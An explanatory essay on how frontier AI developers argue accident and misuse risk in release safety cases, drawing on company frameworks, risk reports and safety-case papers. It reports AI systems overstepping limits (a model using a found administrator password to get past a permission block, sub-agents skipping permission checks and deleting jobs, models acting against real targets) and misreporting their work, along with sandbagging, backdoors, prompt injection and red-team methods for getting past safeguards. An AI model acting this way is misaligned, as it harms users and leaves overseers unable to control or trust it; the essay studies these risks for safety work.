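# Arguing accident risk and misuse risk in the safety case for releasing a frontier AI model

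## What a release safety case is, and what it means by accident and misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works have long had to write them. Since about 2024 researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. The usual occasion is a model's release, when the developer has to explain why letting people use it is unlikely to lead to severe harm.

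A model could cause severe harm in two ways. In an accident, the model does something harmful that no human intended. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the model helps. The large developers have tended to address these risks with different tests and different safeguards. But the accident and misuse arguments may not be independent, since a finding about the model that undermined one might also undermine the other.

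### The four parts of a safety case

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, under which a safety case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must hold for a particular application in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) identifies four parts in such definitions. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments explain why the evidence gives good reason to think the system meets the objectives. The evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the company plans to handle incidents. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can access the model, through what interface, with which protections running and for how long.

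Objectives and scope together give the top claim, the single statement about outcomes that the whole case has to establish. A developer who reports only that it ran the best available tests or followed its own policy has described a process, but hasn't claimed anything about how much harm to expect. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it isn't.

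Every case also needs an acceptance criterion, which is the condition, or the level of residual risk (the risk that remains after counting all the safeguards), at which release is acceptable. There is no agreed figure. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the example of a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe on the order of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage at any point while the model is on release. For a one-year release, the second figure is about 10,000 times higher, though the comparison is rough because the harms differ.

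### One claim taken apart

Buhl and colleagues sketch an early safety case for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, which gives access to it without handing over its weights. An AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. They argue that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and they split this claim into capability "red lines", which are abilities the model must not have.

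The table below traces the argument about one red line down to its evidence. The line is roughly OpenAI's threshold for rating a model "High" in biology, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies posted on the forum LessWrong, summarises it. The lettered claims adapt the standard form that Clymer and colleagues give for this kind of argument. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, and a proxy task is a test that stands in for the dangerous activity.

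| Level | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Open to anyone through the API, the model has a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths | The claim about red lines |
| Red lines | The model crosses none of the red lines, and a model that crosses none of them cannot cause such an event | Report on how the developer identified risks; expert consultation on where the lines belong; a claim like the next one for each line |
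| One red line | The model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert make a known biological or chemical weapon | Claims A to E |
| A | The red team has found the routes that a real attacker would find | Report by external red-teamers |
| B | A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot help anyone along those routes | Expert judgement |
| C | The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning aimed at them | Evaluation report |
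| D | Such fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it | Trials of the fine-tuning method |
| E | All this stays true while the model is on release | Forecast of later improvements |

A reviewer has to check that at every step the lower claims, if true, imply the higher one, and that the evidence supports the claims at the bottom. In this example the step up to the top claim looks weakest, because the evidence could only show that the model falls short of thresholds that experts chose. It could not yield a number like one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like their sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems, and they expect early cases to rely on proxies such as capability thresholds instead of a measured risk. Their sketch allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that people wrap around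 a model), and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

Claim D concerns elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capability in a test. Elicitation can fail because testers don't try hard enough. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that Anthropic, under its 2025 policy, tested versions of its models without the usual safety training, on the assumption that a thief with the weights could remove that training. Elicitation can also fail because of sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the areas that still need threat models and better evaluations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently for that reason. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*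 reports that OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers track evaluation awareness during training and set thresholds for blocking.

Claim D is also an example of a shared assumption, a statement that both the accident argument and the misuse argument depend on. If testers have missed a model's skill in chemistry, the developer cannot rule out either that a terrorist will use that skill or that the model will use it unprompted.

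Writers of safety cases usually draw a breakdown like this as a diagram, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation, which Clymer and colleagues use, rectangles hold the claims (or "goals") and parallelograms hold the strategies that justify splitting a goal into smaller ones. A writer can also attach a probability to each box and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate. In the other notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, an "argument" is only the reasoning that ties a specific claim to a specific piece of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

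Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. Without that argument, a reader has to guess why a test score supports the conclusion. AISI is unsure how much structure suits AI safety cases, and expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation.

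### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

The example above is an inability argument, and Clymer and colleagues distinguish it from three others:

- In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- In a control argument, the developer claims that measures around the model, such as monitoring, would stop it from causing harm that it might otherwise be capable of.
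- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it robustly behaves as intended.
- In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisors, themselves at least as credible as human decision-makers, that the model is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful, and the move away from inability arguments has already begun. Anthropic treats a model as dangerous if it cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below a capability threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, which it released with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The safety case for such a model depends mainly on the protections. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues warned that there were no well-established methods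 for supporting arguments other than inability.

These categories don't line up with accident and misuse, because each covers risks from both users and models. The red team in an inability argument looks for strategies open to users and to the AI systems themselves. A control argument pessimistically assumes that some users and some models are pursuing the most effective route to catastrophe they have. Trustworthiness covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) as well as truthfulness. A developer that wants to separate its accident argument from its misuse argument therefore has to divide them some other way.

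### Who wanted the harm

Misuse and accidents differ in whether a person intended the harm. Suppose a hospital loses its patient records. If a criminal used a model to break in and wipe them, that is misuse. If the hospital's staff asked a model to clear out old backups, and it deleted the live records after confusing two folders, that is an accident, in this case an honest error, because nobody wanted the records deleted.

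If the model instead runs into a permission block, finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to finish the job, and then tells the staff that everything went normally, the loss is still an accident in the sense used here, because no human intended it. It is also a case of misalignment, meaning that the model pursued aims or methods that its developer and user did not want. This definition of "accident" depends only on what the people involved wanted, so it applies even though the word may seem odd for behaviour that looks so purposeful. The writer of a safety case therefore doesn't have to settle whether a model can intend anything. Some threats remain borderline, such as a model that seeks out criminals and collaborates with them.

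OpenAI saw milder behaviour of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it scrapped in September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

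Developers' arguments about accident risk before a release are mostly about misalignment. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, OpenAI's 2025 framework had one set of safeguards against malicious users and another against misaligned AI. That same year, Google DeepMind's framework had a section on AI systems that purposefully undermine human control, and Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" about models with misaligned goals. The policies cover honest error much less, probably in part because they start from dangerous capabilities, which an honest error needn't involve. A weaker model may well confuse two folders more often than a stronger one. Buhl and colleagues count malfunction among the risks that inability arguments cannot yet address.

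OpenAI addresses error indirectly. It counts a model's ability to understand and follow instructions, even vague ones, among its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect unwanted behaviour, whether mistakes or unsafe conduct, from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its plan to cheat before cheating is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing out the plan.

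The central idea in misuse risk is uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with the other means available. A model that repeats what any textbook on the subject contains gives very little uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming. Developers estimate uplift within a threat model, which describes how the model, and any people involved, could bring about a particular harm. For the weapon in the table, the threat model would cover who the non-expert is, which steps that person could not manage alone, and what the model would have to supply. Accident risk also needs threat models, though the path to harm may start with an ordinary request.

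A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks or detects harmful use or behaviour. OpenAI lists several safeguards against malicious users, including refusals that hold up under attack, monitoring of use, and access for trusted people only. Its list for misaligned models includes alignment, oversight by humans and other AI systems, and restrictions on what the model can reach. Both lists include some form of monitoring, so a monitoring failure could weaken the arguments about both misuse and accident risk.

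### The documents that stand in for a safety case

Developers rarely publish anything labelled a "safety case", so a reader has to look for the parts in other documents. One of these is the safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets out which capabilities the developer tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open up new ones. A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and that phrase is in effect an acceptance criterion without a number. Some of these documents now also address legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act.

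A developer uses a system card to report the tests, safeguards and risk findings for a particular model, and a periodic risk report to argue how much risk its models pose across several threat models.

System cards and safety frameworks tend to lack an argument that connects their evidence to a conclusion about risk. Buhl and colleagues suggest that system cards arguably make inability arguments already, but only implicitly, because the reader has to work out why the results mean low risk. A developer who shows that a model stays below every threshold in its framework still has to explain why the thresholds are in the right place. Google DeepMind goes further than most on paper, since its 2025 framework made deploying a model with dangerous capabilities conditional on a safety case that an internal council had approved.

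Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the AI Security Institute, that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case. Among other things, they don't know how to specify the top-level claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines cover training runs but not release. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

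Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object to the focus on release. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and is maintained until the system goes out of service. The case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests mostly on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and only in small part on the fact that it didn't crash in testing. They argue that a case based on tests at the end shows only that the developer looked for problems and found none. Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release. But the objection does apply to the documents that developers actually publish, and it probably matters more for accident risk than for misuse risk. A developer can limit misuse by adding a classifier or an access rule to a finished model, but misalignment is harder to fix that late because so much of a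 model's behaviour comes from its training.

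## Stating the claim and sorting the threats

The top claim needs to be specific enough that a critic knows what evidence could refute it. "This model is safe to release" is too vague, so the claim should specify the model, who can use it and with what tools, for how long, how severe a harm it covers, and what baseline the developer is measuring against. These details determine which threats the claim covers, so the writer has to settle them before dividing the threats between an accident argument and a misuse argument.

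An invented claim for a model like the one in the hospital example might run as follows:

> For twelve months after release, version 3.2 of the model will not materially contribute to any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. This claim covers the model when it runs behind its production classifiers, has web browsing and code execution, and is used by customers, staff or contractors.

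The writer still has to add a probability, which comes from the acceptance criterion.

### What the claim has to specify

A model's name may not identify it precisely enough for a safety claim. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic puts broader blocking classifiers on Fable 5 and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A safety finding about Fable 5 may depend on those classifiers, in which case it is weak evidence about Mythos 5. For a similar reason, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals.

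Outside reviewers also need this scope. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, restates Anthropic's claim before judging it. The claim is that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any domain is very low. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. Because the claim covers any domain, evidence about software alone would not be enough.

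The claim has to cover everyone who can use the model, including people who are not customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such group. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who supply human feedback. There were roughly 50,000 of them, vetted only by the companies that hired them, and the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, as ai.rud.is recounts. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But a claim limited to the public API could have stayed true for all eleven months while the contractors' traffic went unfiltered. The claim also has to list the model's tools, because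 a model can delete data only if it has tools that let it do so.

A release case needs its own start and end dates because a company-wide risk report and a release rarely coincide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report comes out every three to six months, not with each new model. The August report covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic commits to a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but Anthropic judges what counts as "significantly".

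Published severity thresholds differ enormously, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage without injuring anyone would meet the second threshold but not the first. Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A claim of "no catastrophic risk" could therefore be true in Anthropic's sense but false under California's definition.

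The last detail to specify is whether the claim concerns absolute or marginal risk. In its February report, Anthropic describes marginal risk as the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ greatly. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change very little, while the public faces the danger from all five.

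A fixed baseline avoids some of this. OpenAI's threshold for High biological capability compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. By contrast, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the twelve companies they assessed measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could let standards weaken across the industry. Anthropic still allows a marginal argument, but its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

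Marginal arguments also suit misuse better than accidents. A criminal whom one model refuses may get the same help from another, so the refusal may prevent little harm. But if a model wipes a hospital's records, its developer can't defend the release by pointing out that a rival's model is just as likely to make such a mistake, unless the hospital would otherwise have given the rival's model the same job and permissions. A writer who uses a marginal baseline for misuse can't simply carry it over to accidents.

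### How threats escape both arguments

The hospital could lose its records even if the developer is right that malicious customers cannot get serious help from its model and that the model has no harmful goals of its own. A stranger could hide instructions in an email that the model reads. An employee of the developer could use an unrestricted copy. Or the hospital's staff could give the model more access than the job needed, and the model could make a mistake.

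The safest way to divide the case is to state one top claim about harm from any cause, and then split it by whether some human intended the harm. That is a yes-or-no question, so the split covers every threat. Splitting the claim into "malicious users" and "misaligned models", two prominent groups of threats, could leave out many threats that fit neither.

Definitions can also change. In February, Anthropic counted sabotage as a threat even when it came from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that by August the corresponding chapter on misalignment explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. Zvi objects that incidental harm can be just as serious, citing the incidents at OpenAI that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

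An incident in the same August report shows how hard the line is to apply. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because neither the employee's usage nor the sub-agents were monitored. An accident argument that covers all unintended harm would cover the deletion, but without monitoring records, nobody can say whether one limited to misalignment would.

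A claim's scope can also be narrower than a reader first assumed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that some passages concerned only risks from alignment failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Both changes made the claims narrower and easier to check, and a reviewer should push for such changes before release.

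### A procedure for sorting threats

The following steps are one way to make sure that each threat has an argument responsible for it.

1. List the threat models as plain descriptions of how harm would come about, without calling any of them "misuse" or "misalignment" yet. Company frameworks, laws and past incidents will supply most of the list.
2. For each one, ask whether a human must intend the harm. If the harm can happen without anyone wanting it, the accident argument has to cover that version, even if a criminal could exploit the same weakness.
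3. Ask whether the model must act against instructions, and whose. If it must disobey the developer or the customer, evidence about the model's behaviour bears on the threat. If it only does as it is told, the case has to depend on limits to who can instruct it and what it can reach.
4. Name the safeguard that is meant to stop the threat, and check that it operates where the threat arises. If there isn't one, either add one, show that the harm is too unlikely or too small to matter, or exclude the threat from the top claim in words that a reader will notice.

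The table applies these questions to eight cases. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only in response to a trigger.

| Threat | Must a human intend the harm? | Must the model act against instructions? | Safeguard meant to stop it | Responsible argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
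| A customer seeks help with a known biological weapon | Yes | Yes, the developer's | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring | Misuse |
| A third party uses prompt injection | Yes, but not the customer | Yes, the customer's | Resistance to injection, limits on tools | Misuse |
| An insider uses a model without refusals | Yes | No | Internal access rules, logging | Misuse |
| A thief runs stolen weights | Yes | No, since the thief can retrain it | Security of the weights | Misuse |
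| Someone plants a backdoor | Yes, when planting it | Yes, the developer's | Checks on training data and code, alignment tests | Both |
| A careless user delegates too much | No | No | Narrow permissions, human approval | Accident |
| A misaligned model sabotages safety research | No | Yes, the developer's | Alignment, monitoring, code review | Accident |
| A misaligned model recruits or helps a malicious person | Yes, though the model may begin it | Yes, the developer's | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring | Both |

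In the prompt injection case, the customer is innocent, so vetting customers or banning accounts does not help. Ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic considered an attacker who hijacks an agent with broad internet access and an exemption from the usual classifiers, and uses it for work on biological weapons. Anthropic judged it extremely unlikely that the attacker would get meaningful help this way. Part of its argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents would already have a strong financial reason to use them for free computing, and Anthropic knows of no significant operation of that kind. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against a single attack on a carefully chosen target, because such an attack need not work reliably or make money.

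A misuse argument can leave out insiders. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends a strong argument about two routes to harm, the use of "product surfaces" and the theft of weights. An employee with an internal tool could cause harm without using either route. Anthropic does recommend an argument that covers malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive, but only at the threshold for fully automated or dramatically accelerated research. Its security standard doesn't fill this gap. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the standard has excluded all sophisticated insiders since May 2025. Before then, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitors for work on biological weapons covered much, but not all, of its internal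 traffic.

Stolen weights are easier to categorize than to defend against, because a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account bans and monitoring. Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop state attackers who have chains of previously unknown software flaws, and according to ai.rud.is the company says no frontier developer can yet do so. A top-level claim about harm from "any user" would therefore overstate what the security can prevent. The developer could exclude theft by states from the claim, but the exclusion should then appear next to the conclusion, where anyone deciding on the release will see it.

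A planted backdoor belongs in both arguments. It is misuse because a person wanted the harm, but testers would see a model that behaves well until the trigger appears, which is also how some forms of misalignment would look. Anthropic's August report, as Zvi explains, calls misalignment "engineered" if someone produced it on purpose, including by poisoning the training data, and "naturally emerging" otherwise. If the misuse team assumes that the alignment tests have dealt with engineered misalignment, and the alignment team has looked only for the natural kind, neither team has covered it.

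A mild form of the last case is no longer purely hypothetical. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in certain computer-use settings, and in some instances knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts. This is evidence about misuse, but Anthropic published it in a risk assessment that dealt largely with what models do without malicious human input, so someone reviewing only the misuse argument might never have read it. A failure to refuse is a simpler explanation than the models wanting the weapons to exist, which the finding doesn't show. The finding does mean that the accident and misuse arguments both need to take account of the same tests.

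### Where companies and laws draw the line

None of the main frameworks divides threats purely by human intention. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern people seeking known or novel chemical or biological weapons, and one concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The fourth, for automated research and development, covers both misuse and accidents. In its February report, Anthropic says that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power if humans control it, and could lead to harm initiated by AI systems if they have dangerous goals. It recommends arguments about state-backed users, insiders, and models "deliberately or inadvertently" trained to have such goals. A developer at this threshold therefore needs both an accident argument and a misuse argument for the same capability.

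OpenAI starts from capabilities instead. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The required safeguards depend on where the model is deployed. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The internal requirement makes sense because a misaligned model inside the company could attack the systems that monitor it. For an external release, OpenAI's table doesn't directly require misalignment safeguards. But the framework also has a "Research Category" for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. If a model has both this ability and a High capability, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response.

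Google DeepMind comes closer to the division between accident and misuse. Its framework sorts capability levels into misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, although research capability can again contribute to either kind of risk. In 2025 the company's researchers also proposed a broader division into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They say a misaligned model knowingly does something its developer did not want, while a model that makes a mistake causes harm without knowing it. Both are accidents in the sense used here. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, none of which is solely at fault, so they don't obviously belong in a safety case about one model.

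The legal categories mostly describe types of harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks, which OpenAI adopts in its *Frontier Governance Framework*: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's version of the weapons category includes "attacks or accidents", so the category alone does not settle whether the accident argument or the misuse argument should cover a given threat. Loss of control includes both a model evading its developer and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

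The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That clause could cover a criminal who leaves an agent running overnight, but it would not cover one with the same goal who directs every step. A developer that copied the statutory wording into its top claim could therefore leave out ordinary hacking in which a person closely supervises the model.

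### What falls between the categories

Offensive cyber capability is the clearest gap in Anthropic's documents. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for it, and ai.rud.is found no chapter on it and no formal rating for it in the August 2026 risk report. Zvi found it missing from the core threat models and called this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

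Yet cyber incidents changed the report's conclusions more than anything else did. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten runs a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5, which AISI was testing without the model's normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. Largely because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The misalignment chapter covers a model that breaks into a company on its own initiative, but no chapter covers a model that does so because a person tells it to.

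Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release because of its offensive capability. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, it also describes real cases of cyber misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and attempts to measure how much harm its models added (Anthropic, 2026). These safeguards and evidence may be good, but they don't include a claim about the remaining risk that a reviewer could test. Anthropic says it uses so few threat models because a small number allows deeper analysis and more robust safeguards, some of which carry over to other risks. That is reasonable if "catastrophic" means a threat to global stability, but leaving out cyberattacks would be hard to justify if the threshold were $1 billion in losses.

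Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, is also missing from Anthropic's four thresholds and from the capabilities OpenAI tracks in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. If so, an inability argument for this threat would be weak, and the release case has to explain what the monitoring would catch and how soon.

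OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if, among other things, it can measure the capability and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The Tracked Categories may therefore also omit harms that are slow or that nobody can yet measure, however large they are. OpenAI investigates some of these as Research Categories, but a developer still has to state in its release case whether the top claim includes them.

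There may also be threats that nobody has listed. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories. The scores measure what the companies wrote down, and their practice may be better. Still, sorting the listed threats won't uncover the others, so at least some testers should work without the list and try to find severe harms that the writers of the case didn't think of.

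## Building the misuse argument

A developer can answer concerns about misuse in two ways. It can argue that the model would give an attacker little help, or it can accept that the model could help and argue that safeguards prevent attackers from getting that help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes an inability case, supported by tests of dangerous capabilities, from a control case, which has to replace it once a model has those capabilities. An inability argument holds wherever the model runs, but a safeguards argument covers only people whose access to the model is subject to the safeguards.

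### Arguing that the model cannot help

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They deliberately left this claim without a number because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk threshold. The developer works down from this claim to test scores in three steps.

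The misuse argument begins with threat models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Uplift here means that the non-expert, using the model, performs as well as someone in a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to test at least the easiest threat models, on the assumption that a model too weak to help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for models than for people, because a model may do some expert work well and still fail at simple tasks.

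Next the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set a pass mark for each, the developer has to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Suppose that apprentices solve 12 tasks out of 40, unaided non-experts solve three, and non-experts with the model solve seven. Under the template, the model would pass even though it more than doubled the non-experts' score.

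Finally, the developer runs the tests. Having people work with the model in a chat window shows how far it helps an unskilled attacker. The developer should also run automated tests, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does more than the attacker could by chatting. The developer also has to show that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability, with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and that the model was not sandbagging.

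Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters" at each level, which are reasons a claim might fail despite its evidence. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. A state may have a private collection of software flaws and could use it to fine-tune the model more effectively than the evaluators can. To allow for gaps in elicitation, the paper suggests setting pass marks conservatively, so that a model somewhat more capable in the real world than in testing still wouldn't be dangerous.

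Nobody can write tests in advance for new kinds of attack, so the template has the developer offer evidence that it will monitor for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Even this inability case therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release. The complaint by Feakins and colleagues about a missing argument applies here. Harm could also occur before the developer reacts, and a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

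The argument fails when the model passes the tests. If the non-experts in the example had solved 13 tasks, nothing else in the template could have supported the claim. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of its offensive ability, so it could hardly claim that the model gives attackers no meaningful help. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. For models like these, the developer can still use capability tests to identify what the safeguards have to withhold.

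Even for a weaker model, the template measures only part of the danger. Goemans and colleagues admit that it addresses attackers' skill but not the number of attacks they can mount. A criminal gang that used a model to run fifty times as many ordinary attacks would not move up a tier. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), much of the real risk comes from attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

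### Measuring the effort of getting past safeguards

Joshua Clymer, who led the work on *Safety Cases*, also led the fullest public attempt at the second kind of argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts with a hypothetical assistant that, without safeguards, would give real help with a dangerous task. The paper's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year.

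The imagined attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an "attempt" only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. To stop this novice, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks customers' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its systems against new ones every 24 hours.

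The developer measures these safeguards as follows.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Members of a red team try to get answers to them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion.
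4. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks after a ban. In the main test nobody loses an account. The developer tells a red-teamer when a ban would have come, and adds the time that it would have cost.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

The result is an estimate of how long an attacker needs to get any given number of harmful requests answered. The estimate is conservative only if the red-teamers are at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and give them no shares in the company.

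The set of requests is harder to choose well, at least in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A red team that submits openly harmful requests may spend weeks getting past the classifiers, while an attacker who breaks the same project into innocent-looking questions gets past them at once. The red team's result would then greatly overstate the effort needed by the attackers who matter most.

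### Turning effort into expected harm

To find out whether the effort is enough to put attackers off, Clymer and colleagues feed it into an "uplift model" with seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How attackers differ in the time *t* they will spend | Experts on the threat |
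| *p*_none(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| *p*_pre(*t*) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day when no safeguard interferes | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Red-team results |

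In each situation, the yearly risk *R* is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral takes that average over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift *U* is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none

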